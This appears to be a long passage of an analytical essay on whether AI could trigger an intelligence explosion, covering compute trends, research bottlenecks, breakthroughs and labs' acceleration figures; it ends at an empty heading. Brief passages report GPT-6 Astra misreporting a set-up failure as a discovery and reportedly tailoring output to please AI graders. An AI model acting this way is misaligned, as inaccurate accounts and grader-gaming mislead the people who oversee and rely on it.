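The AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, added a feedback loop to the hardware trend. In Ord's simplified version, computers double in speed every two years until AI takes over the research behind the doublings. After the next doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so they do two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes half a year. The total is

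*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

Solomonoff's own model had the cost of computing halve every four years, and it also included spending:

*dc/dt = Rx*

*d(ln x)/dt = Ac*

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, both human and artificial, *x* is how much computing power a dollar buys, and *R* is the rate of spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, the same money buys more AI researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the community grows. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

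If a year's spending could buy as many AI researchers as there were human researchers at the start, *c* would become infinite in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth, more than 21. So with a budget a hundred times smaller, the explosion would take less than five times as long to arrive.

Solomonoff expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold, though he didn't take the infinity literally. He warned that the equations assumed computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past price declines had already required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

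The four-year total also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but Ord points out that Moore's Law has required more and more labour and money. If each doubling takes 50% more research than the last, and the researchers still get twice as fast, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before and the total is eight years. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes two years. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down. For software, *r* measures the same balance.

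New chips also have to be manufactured before any AI can run on them, which adds a further delay. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Ord suggests that developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. If no doubling could take less than a year, the series would be 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, and after ten years computers would be 512 times as fast, compared with 32 times at the old pace. Even progress that fast wouldn't produce a takeoff within months.

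Physical limits will eventually end Moore's law, since chip factories already work at close to the scale of individual atoms. But people have often been wrong about when. Moravec recounts that engineers in the mid-1970s thought the end was near when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, at about 0.1 micrometres, and chips kept improving after that too.

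Computers didn't improve as quickly as Moravec's graph suggested. He thought computer performance was doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s, and saw hints that the pace would increase. Since the early 2010s, the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI.

### Where the extra compute came from

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown much faster than that, about fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 a year for cheaper computing.

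Another Epoch AI analysis divides the growth in training compute since 2018, about 4.2-fold a year, into three parts. Each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, trained for about 1.5 times as long, and used chips that were about 1.4 times as fast. These multiply to somewhat less than 4.2 because the data are incomplete.

Smaller transistors account for only a small part of the improvement in chips. Dally calculates that a single Nvidia chip became about 5,000 times as fast at running AI models between 2012 and 2024. His approximate breakdown is:

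| Change | Gain in speed |
|---|---:|
| Less precise numbers | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× |
| Finer manufacturing | 3× |
| Skipping zeros in the calculation | 2× |
| Larger chips | 2× |

The biggest gain came from using shorter numbers. AI models can still work when each number takes up 4 or 8 bits instead of 32, and halving the length roughly doubles the chip's speed.

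The second-biggest gain came from getting more work out of each instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes energy, whatever the instruction does. This overhead is about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic when the instruction performs a single multiplication and addition. It falls to about a fifth of the energy of the arithmetic when the instruction multiplies whole grids of numbers.

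Finer manufacturing gave a threefold gain over 12 years, or about 10% a year. At that rate, training compute would take more than 15 years to grow as much as it actually did in one year. The threefold figure understates the importance of small transistors, because they also make room for the specialised circuits behind some of the other gains. Even so, Moore's Law explains only a small part of the growth in AI compute.

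Some of the other sources of growth are running out. Epoch AI sees little or no room for shorter numbers. Dally is more optimistic and expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving data more efficiently. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. Further growth would then have to come mainly from buying more chips.

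### Power, money and memory

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. A company's computing power can grow faster than this if the company takes a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But the leading companies' computing power can't keep growing faster than the industry's once they use most of its chips.

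The cost is also becoming enormous. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If that continued for three more years, Anthropic would be spending more than $2.5 trillion a year.

One AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak electricity demand. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but companies install new ones faster than that. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt site still takes about two years to build.

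Epoch AI considers memory perhaps the main constraint on chip production in late 2025. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that comes mostly from three companies. Those companies also make the memory in phones, cars and games consoles, so demand from AI pushed up prices in those industries during 2025.

### Improving AI without more hardware

New hardware takes so long to arrive that an explosion lasting only months would have to come mostly from better software. AI has already made small improvements of this kind. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the time to train a language model by 1%.

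Software research still uses a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between compute for training models, for running AI researchers and for experiments. A shortage of any of these could slow progress. About half the runs in Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion, but the simulations include only the compute for running AI researchers. Shortages of the other two could make an explosion less likely than his results suggest.

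Experiments could be a serious bottleneck. Suppose a company has thousands of times as many AI researchers but no more compute for experiments. The researchers could plan each experiment more carefully and try their ideas on small models first. But if they eventually have to test every promising idea on a large model, most of them will have to wait for compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They use a standard economic formula, which with equal weights on the two inputs is

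*F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

*F* is research effort, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If *K* stays fixed while *L* grows 10,000-fold, research effort grows about 2,550-fold when *σ* is 2, but less than twofold when *σ* is ½.

When *σ* is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI's help.

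To estimate *σ*, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. They did the calculation in two ways:

- If research depends on the total amount of compute, *σ* is 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute.
- If research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, *σ* is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

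The results differ because the largest models kept growing, so experiments near their size became more expensive even though each unit of compute became cheaper.

Neither estimate is very reliable. There are only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio comes from one report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it keeps the number of large experiments constant in the data.

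A value of zero also fits poorly with the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, though Anthropic was adding compute rapidly at the same time.

The answer depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the main improvements, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Combined, all the changes they tested gave only about an eightfold gain in efficiency.

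Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing progress to two changes that help more as models get larger. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They estimate that the gain was about 77 times at the scale of leading models in 2017. The second change was a better rule for dividing compute between making models larger and training them on more text.

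On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. But the largest model in their experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), so their figures for large models are extrapolations.

If they are right, much of what looked like progress in algorithms came from running existing algorithms on more compute. A company with fixed hardware wouldn't get those gains, so *r* could be lower for a software-only explosion than historical data suggest. An explosion is still possible, because AI companies already have huge amounts of compute, and AI researchers could look for new algorithms that work well at today's scale.

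Small experiments would have shown the benefit of only one of the two changes. The Transformer already beat the LSTM in small models, so a small test would have identified the better design, though it would have understated the advantage. The old rule for dividing compute worked about as well as the new one at the scale where its inventors tested it, and did worse only in larger models.

### Moore's Law, more compute or neither

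An intelligence explosion could depend on Moore's Law, on more compute from any source, or on neither. Solomonoff's version needs computing to keep getting cheaper, whether through smaller transistors or some other technology. But compute can grow even if computing doesn't get cheaper, as long as companies can afford more chips. If computing stopped getting cheaper but spending on training kept rising at its recent pace, training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Better chips would matter much more once spending levelled off. At the rate of improvement since 2023, they would increase the compute a fixed budget buys by about 50% a year.

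Moore's Law could affect when AI becomes good enough at research to start an explosion, but it would have little effect over the following months. Performance per dollar rises only about 22% in half a year, and companies would have to run the explosion on chips they already had or were about to receive. An explosion needs neither Moore's Law nor more compute if AI researchers can learn enough from experiments on existing hardware. But if each advance requires larger experiments than the last, AI can improve only as fast as companies can add chips and data centres, and the takeoff would probably last years.

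## Whether it depends on new theoretical breakthroughs

Even with plenty of compute, an intelligence explosion might stop for lack of a new idea. Many AI researchers think superintelligence depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. They think developers can't make up for these by scaling, which means training models of roughly today's design with more compute and data. The equations for an intelligence explosion leave this possibility out, because in them more research effort always brings some further progress.

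### The case that basic ideas are missing

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, called the heavy focus on scaling without a deeper understanding of AI "misplaced", according to HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that AI needs an internal model of the world that it can use to predict the results of its actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that developers would have to combine neural networks with programs that handle explicit symbols and rules.

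Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is a more surprising critic, because his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a favourite of people who believe in scaling. It argues that general methods using lots of computation work best in the long run. Sutton thinks companies are scaling the wrong method. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models mostly imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their own actions.

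These critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also made these statements between 2022 and 2025, before AI's recent successes in mathematics.

The best-known evidence of wider doubt comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Its 2025 report on the future of AI research included a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking in general.

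It isn't clear what counted as a current approach. Models that learn by attempting problems and checking their answers were new at the time, and some respondents may have counted them as further scaling and others as a new idea. The question also had no time frame, so someone who expected the missing idea within two years could give the same answer as someone who expected it in fifty.

The question was about AGI, which is roughly where a takeoff begins, so the answers don't show how fast a takeoff would be.

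### What AI can and can't do in late 2026

The AAAI panel's list of weaknesses included long-term planning, continual learning and lasting memory of events, according to The Decoder. Four abilities matter most for an AI meant to improve itself: learning continually, learning from few examples, judging work that has no checkable answer, and choosing good research questions.

Unlike a person, a language model doesn't normally get better at a job by doing it for a year, because its parameters stay fixed after training. Developers have tried to make up for this by giving models better ways to keep notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one such method. Earlier models summarised their work whenever they ran out of room for more text, and each summary could lose details such as why a repair had failed. Astra can keep notes throughout a long job and search its earlier messages for anything the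 notes left out. This helps it finish the job, which is different from becoming more skilled at it.

Better memory can still make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. The model was the same both times, so the lower score was mostly due to limited memory rather than limited ability, and engineers removed that limit without any new theory of learning.

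The same test is the best evidence that AI can learn from few examples. When ARC Prize launched it, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. Astra later used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it learned new rules faster than people do. Astra had already learned from a huge amount of data, but human players also bring years of experience to a new game.

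AI does worse when it gets no feedback on whether it has understood the examples. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. A model that guesses a game's rules wrongly soon makes a failed move, but it gets no similar feedback when it makes a bad chart.

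### Judging research and choosing what to study

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. They used an AI model to write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussion and in which one proposal scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. For the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, they estimate that human researchers agree 77% of the time.

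The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 choices would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so this is weak evidence that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one below it (Sarah Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. A commenter on the *TASTE* post doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The answers counted as correct are themselves opinions, and the low agreement before discussion suggests that human experts are unreliable judges too. An AI with unusual but correct views about research would score badly.

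*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided that problem by measuring results. It gave models and human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. The model or person designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. If a model needs 10 hours to reach a score that took the best expert 20, its compute multiplier is 2.

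Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was better than the best of the experts who tried each task, at least at getting good results quickly. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. If we ignore how much compute the models used, their scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If both trends continued for a year, the multiplier would rise 16-fold and the final scores about 1.8-fold. So AI is rapidly getting better at reaching a given result with fewer experiments, but its best results are not improving any faster than before. The slower trend may matter more for an explosion that depends on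 new ideas.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model. The model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and its probability that better research judgement alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that eight tasks, which they designed to give quick feedback, represent the research that leading companies do.

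TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests more of that choice. It gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and compared these with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models identified the fields' topics and general methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that human researchers went on to use.

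Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these weren't good ideas that human researchers had missed. Across all the AI proposals, ratings trailed those of the human papers most in expected success, and the gap was narrowest in presentation.

### Great mathematicians, unreliable colleagues

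In the autumn of 2026, AI solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes this result and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

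GeekRadar (December 2026) reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December by constructing four-dimensional spaces that match an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. AI also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces inside atoms. The written version of the proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

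These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only rearrange what people already know. Many computer scientists had built work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so an AI that merely absorbed expert opinion would have assumed it was true. Anthropic separately refuted the hypothesis and reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that a Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

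The same strength appears in physics, on a smaller scale. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which might take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of them correctly, for less than $3 a problem.

In October, Epoch AI had models do ordinary research tasks, such as planning a project, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the remaining requirements may be the hardest.

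A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then reported the failures as an important discovery about the models, when a careful person would have suspected the set-up first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November, none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to decide whether its own research has succeeded.

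People also chose the famous problems that AI solved. Mathematicians had spent decades, sometimes more than a century, deciding that these questions mattered and stating them precisely. The proofs show that AI can have deep new ideas once it has a precise question, but they are much weaker evidence that it can find such a question itself.

### Whether success carries over

A computer can check a proof step by step, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail, and developers can train a model on problems where they know whether it succeeded. A research plan is harder to check because it might take years to find out whether it works. Chan and colleagues say the key question is how widely AI can use this kind of learning.

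Models that are about equally good at checkable problems can differ at other tasks, so skill at those problems doesn't automatically carry over. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of test results, but in the November round Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wants.

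Skills don't carry over completely even between fields where computers can check the work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

On the other hand, AI is also getting better at work without checkable answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge arguments in areas such as philosophy and AI risk, whether their opinions are consistent, and how they reason about unusual decisions. The best model scored 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues put the highest realistic score at about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off.

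The Epoch AI results support the same conclusion, if the two rounds are comparable. Claude Fable rose from 65% to 82% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, while Astra stayed at 65%. Open-ended work can therefore improve quickly, though it doesn't improve every time a model gets better at mathematics.

Developers could try to check such work by having another AI grade it. Cooper and colleagues found that a model could rate new arguments fairly accurately after seeing a few that experts had rated. But Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what a person wanted. An imperfect grader's ratings become a less reliable measure of quality as a model tailors its work more closely to them.

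AI research is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a philosophical argument. A developer can measure whether a change makes a model more accurate, but it is harder to tell whether a line of research is worth pursuing. That would explain why Opus 5.5 could beat experts at designing experiments on a set problem, while other strong models did barely better than chance at choosing between proposals. An AI with this mixture of abilities could greatly speed up research that people had already planned, but it might still follow a poor plan for a long time.

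### What counts as a breakthrough

People who say AI needs a breakthrough often mean different things by the word. A reasonable definition is an idea that gives AI an ability developers couldn't have got from earlier methods with any amount of compute they could realistically buy. A *theoretical* breakthrough would also have to explain something researchers didn't know about intelligence or learning, so that they could derive a new method from it instead of finding one by trial and error.

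*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by researchers at Google, introduced the Transformer. Its main part, called attention, lets a network determine which other words matter for understanding each word. Translation researchers had used attention since 2014, alongside older networks that read words one at a time. The Google team removed the older networks, so chips could process all the words of a training text at once. By this definition, the Transformer was engineering, because the team had no new theory of language or learning and showed that the design worked by getting better translations with less training.

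Whether the Transformer counts as a breakthrough at all depends on the year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it had a 77-fold advantage for the leading models of 2017. At the recent growth rate of training compute, developers could have made up that advantage in less than three years, so at first the Transformer was a very good way to save compute. But its advantage grows with scale, and it may have become a breakthrough by 2026, because building today's models with the older design might take more compute than anyone has.

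Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards is the other obvious test. A model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the right ones. The basic mathematics dates back to at least 1992, when Ronald Williams published a well-known version of the learning rule. But a model that never finds a right answer has no success to learn from, so the method couldn't do much until scaling produced language models that could solve some hard problems by themselves. Developers had such models by 2024.

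This was probably a breakthrough in ability, because models learned to work through long problems in a way that further training on text alone hadn't achieved, but it wasn't a theoretical breakthrough. It also makes scaling and new ideas look less like alternatives, since the idea needed scale.

Neither case shows that the next advance will be similar. Continual learning might require a theory of how a system can keep learning without damaging what it has already learned. But the two most important changes behind today's AI came from combining known parts and testing the result, and AI can already do much of that work.

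### If a breakthrough is needed, who finds it?

OpenAI's leaders came close to saying that no breakthrough is needed when they launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Latent Space, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. But an intern usually works on questions that someone else has chosen, so Pachocki's description doesn't imply that Astra can choose its own research questions, which is the ability AI most clearly lacks.

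Mollick (2026) is a little more cautious in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with gaps that are now hard to describe. The argument that no breakthrough is needed is that developers will fill these gaps one by one, as they did with memory in ARC-AGI-3. This argument would look much weaker if models kept improving at mathematics for another two years and still couldn't choose a good experiment.

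Many sceptics argue that a takeoff must be far away because AI needs breakthroughs. This follows only if the breakthroughs will take a long time to find. The usual evidence is that people have worked on some of these problems for decades, but that shows only how fast human researchers find ideas.

A third possibility is that AI needs new ideas and will find them itself, or help people find them much sooner. Chan and colleagues include new approaches to AI among the improvements automated research could produce. One of their co-authors is Andrew Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with Sutton. Someone can therefore agree with Sutton that today's methods are missing something important and still think an explosion could come soon.

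AI has already made small contributions to the methods used to build it. Ord mentions a 2016 system that found better ways to train neural networks and a 2022 system that found a faster way to multiply grids of numbers, which is most of what AI chips do. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. OpenAI thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

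None of these is a new theory of intelligence. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to what sceptics have in mind, because it overturned a basic assumption in a neighbouring field. Since AI did that, it is hard to insist that only people can have the ideas AI still needs.

Suppose an idea would take human researchers 20 years to find. If AI makes all of the work ten times faster, finding it takes two years. If AI can speed up only half of the work, because the rest depends on human judgement about what to try, finding it takes 11 years. Both cases require a breakthrough, so knowing that one is needed gives us very little information by itself about the date.

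An AI with poor research judgement might still discover how to give an AI good judgement, because inventors don't need the abilities they build into their inventions. The people who wrote the first chess program to beat the world champion couldn't have beaten him, but they could tell that the program was improving because it won more games.

So a great deal depends on whether researchers can write a test for the missing ability. They probably can for continual learning, by giving a model a new job and measuring after a month whether it has improved without forgetting its old skills. An AI could then try thousands of designs against that test, within the limits of its compute. Good judgement about research is much harder to test, because the real result may not be known for years and the quick substitute is to ask experts, who often disagree. Of the four missing abilities, AI seems least likely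 to find this one by searching.

A missing idea could even make a takeoff more sudden, if it is the last one needed and nothing works without it. Companies would keep building data centres while they looked for it, and whoever found it could use it on all that hardware at once. A longer wait for the breakthrough, which sceptics may be right to expect, would leave more compute available when the takeoff began.

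## What the AI companies' own figures show

If AI is already speeding up its own development, progress should be getting faster, and each gain in speed should lead to another. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. A new method or a burst of spending can make that line steeper once, but a self-improvement loop strong enough for an intelligence explosion would keep making it steeper.

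A company can use AI heavily without having such a loop. Suppose programming takes up a quarter of a research team's time, and AI cuts that time by 80%. AI now does most of the programming, but the team works only 1.25 times as fast. So the share of work that AI does is not a measure of the speed of progress, though it is easier for a company to count.

### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

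Lines of code are easy to count but are a poor measure of research. When code takes almost no effort to write, people ask for programs they would once have done without. A one-line change that makes training more stable may contribute more to research than ten thousand lines of charting software.

A more informative figure is the share of R&D work that AI completes by itself, with people supervising only at a high level. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this kind of figure, along with measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides up its compute.

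That is a very fast rise, but the percentage depends on how a company divides research into tasks and weights them. AI could have a large share by completing a thousand small jobs, even if people made the two decisions that determine whether the new model is any good. METR, which examined Anthropic's research until late October, found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The 26% therefore probably consists mostly of smaller work.

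OpenAI published its own account of research acceleration in September 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it among their evidence that leading models can finish research tasks that would take a human expert hours or even days, whereas the models of 2023 could finish only those that would take seconds. This evidence shows how hard a task AI can do. To know how much faster research is going, we would also need to know how often researchers give AI such tasks and how much sooner their projects finish. Chan and colleagues call the companies' reporting on these matters incomplete and uneven.

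Some researchers distrust the figures altogether. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who thinks the big AI companies are jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic makes a fairly restrained claim in *When AI builds itself*. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its successor with full autonomy, and concedes that "we are not there yet". Recursive self-improvement has clearly begun in the looser sense, in which AI does part of the work.

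### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In 2025, METR directly measured how AI affects programmers' speed by randomly allowing or forbidding its use on each of 246 tasks. The 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

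METR reported on a follow-up in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with AI having no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. Many programmers had declined to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

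The tools in the first trial were far weaker than today's, so its 19% slowdown is little guide to how AI affects programmers now. The trial is still relevant because skilled people misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, and Anthropic's engineers were also judging themselves when they reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A company's researchers also do more than write code, so even a perfect trial of programming speed would measure only part of what matters for the loop.

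### The speed-up in 2024

Test results show how quickly models are improving, regardless of who does the research. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers behind the measure. This means the model completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long.

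Time horizons used to double about every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes METR's newer estimate of about 3.5 months, which raises growth from 3.3-fold to about tenfold a year. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon to a 160-hour working month requires five doublings, or three years at the old pace and about a year and a half at the new one.

A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A modest improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Some of the apparent rapid progress while models were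 crossing the 2-to-30-minute range may have been an illusion. But most models released in 2025 had horizons above half an hour, and horizons kept doubling quickly.

The human task times used in the measure are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving Opus 4.5 a range of 2 to 11 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and AI would be progressing even faster than the trend suggests.

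There is also a ceiling on the time horizons METR can measure. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the test, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Writing tasks that take a person several weeks, and paying people to do them, is slow and expensive. In METR's capability update for November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes a second measure, the METR Capability Index.

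The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it is less affected by the limits of any one set of tasks. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score has risen 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

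AI had little to do with that acceleration, since coding agents in 2024 were too weak to take over much research. Developers had started to use far more reinforcement learning and to let models generate more text before answering. Epoch AI cautions that it is hard to separate the effects of these changes because they came within a few months of one another. One of the four measures in its analysis, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers haven't focused their recent training on work like that.

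One good method developed by people can nearly double the pace of AI progress. After that speed-up, progress was steady. In Epoch AI's data, the leading score rose at a rate of about 15 points a year between September 2024 and December 2025, measured from the first model to the last, and at the same rate over the next six months.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

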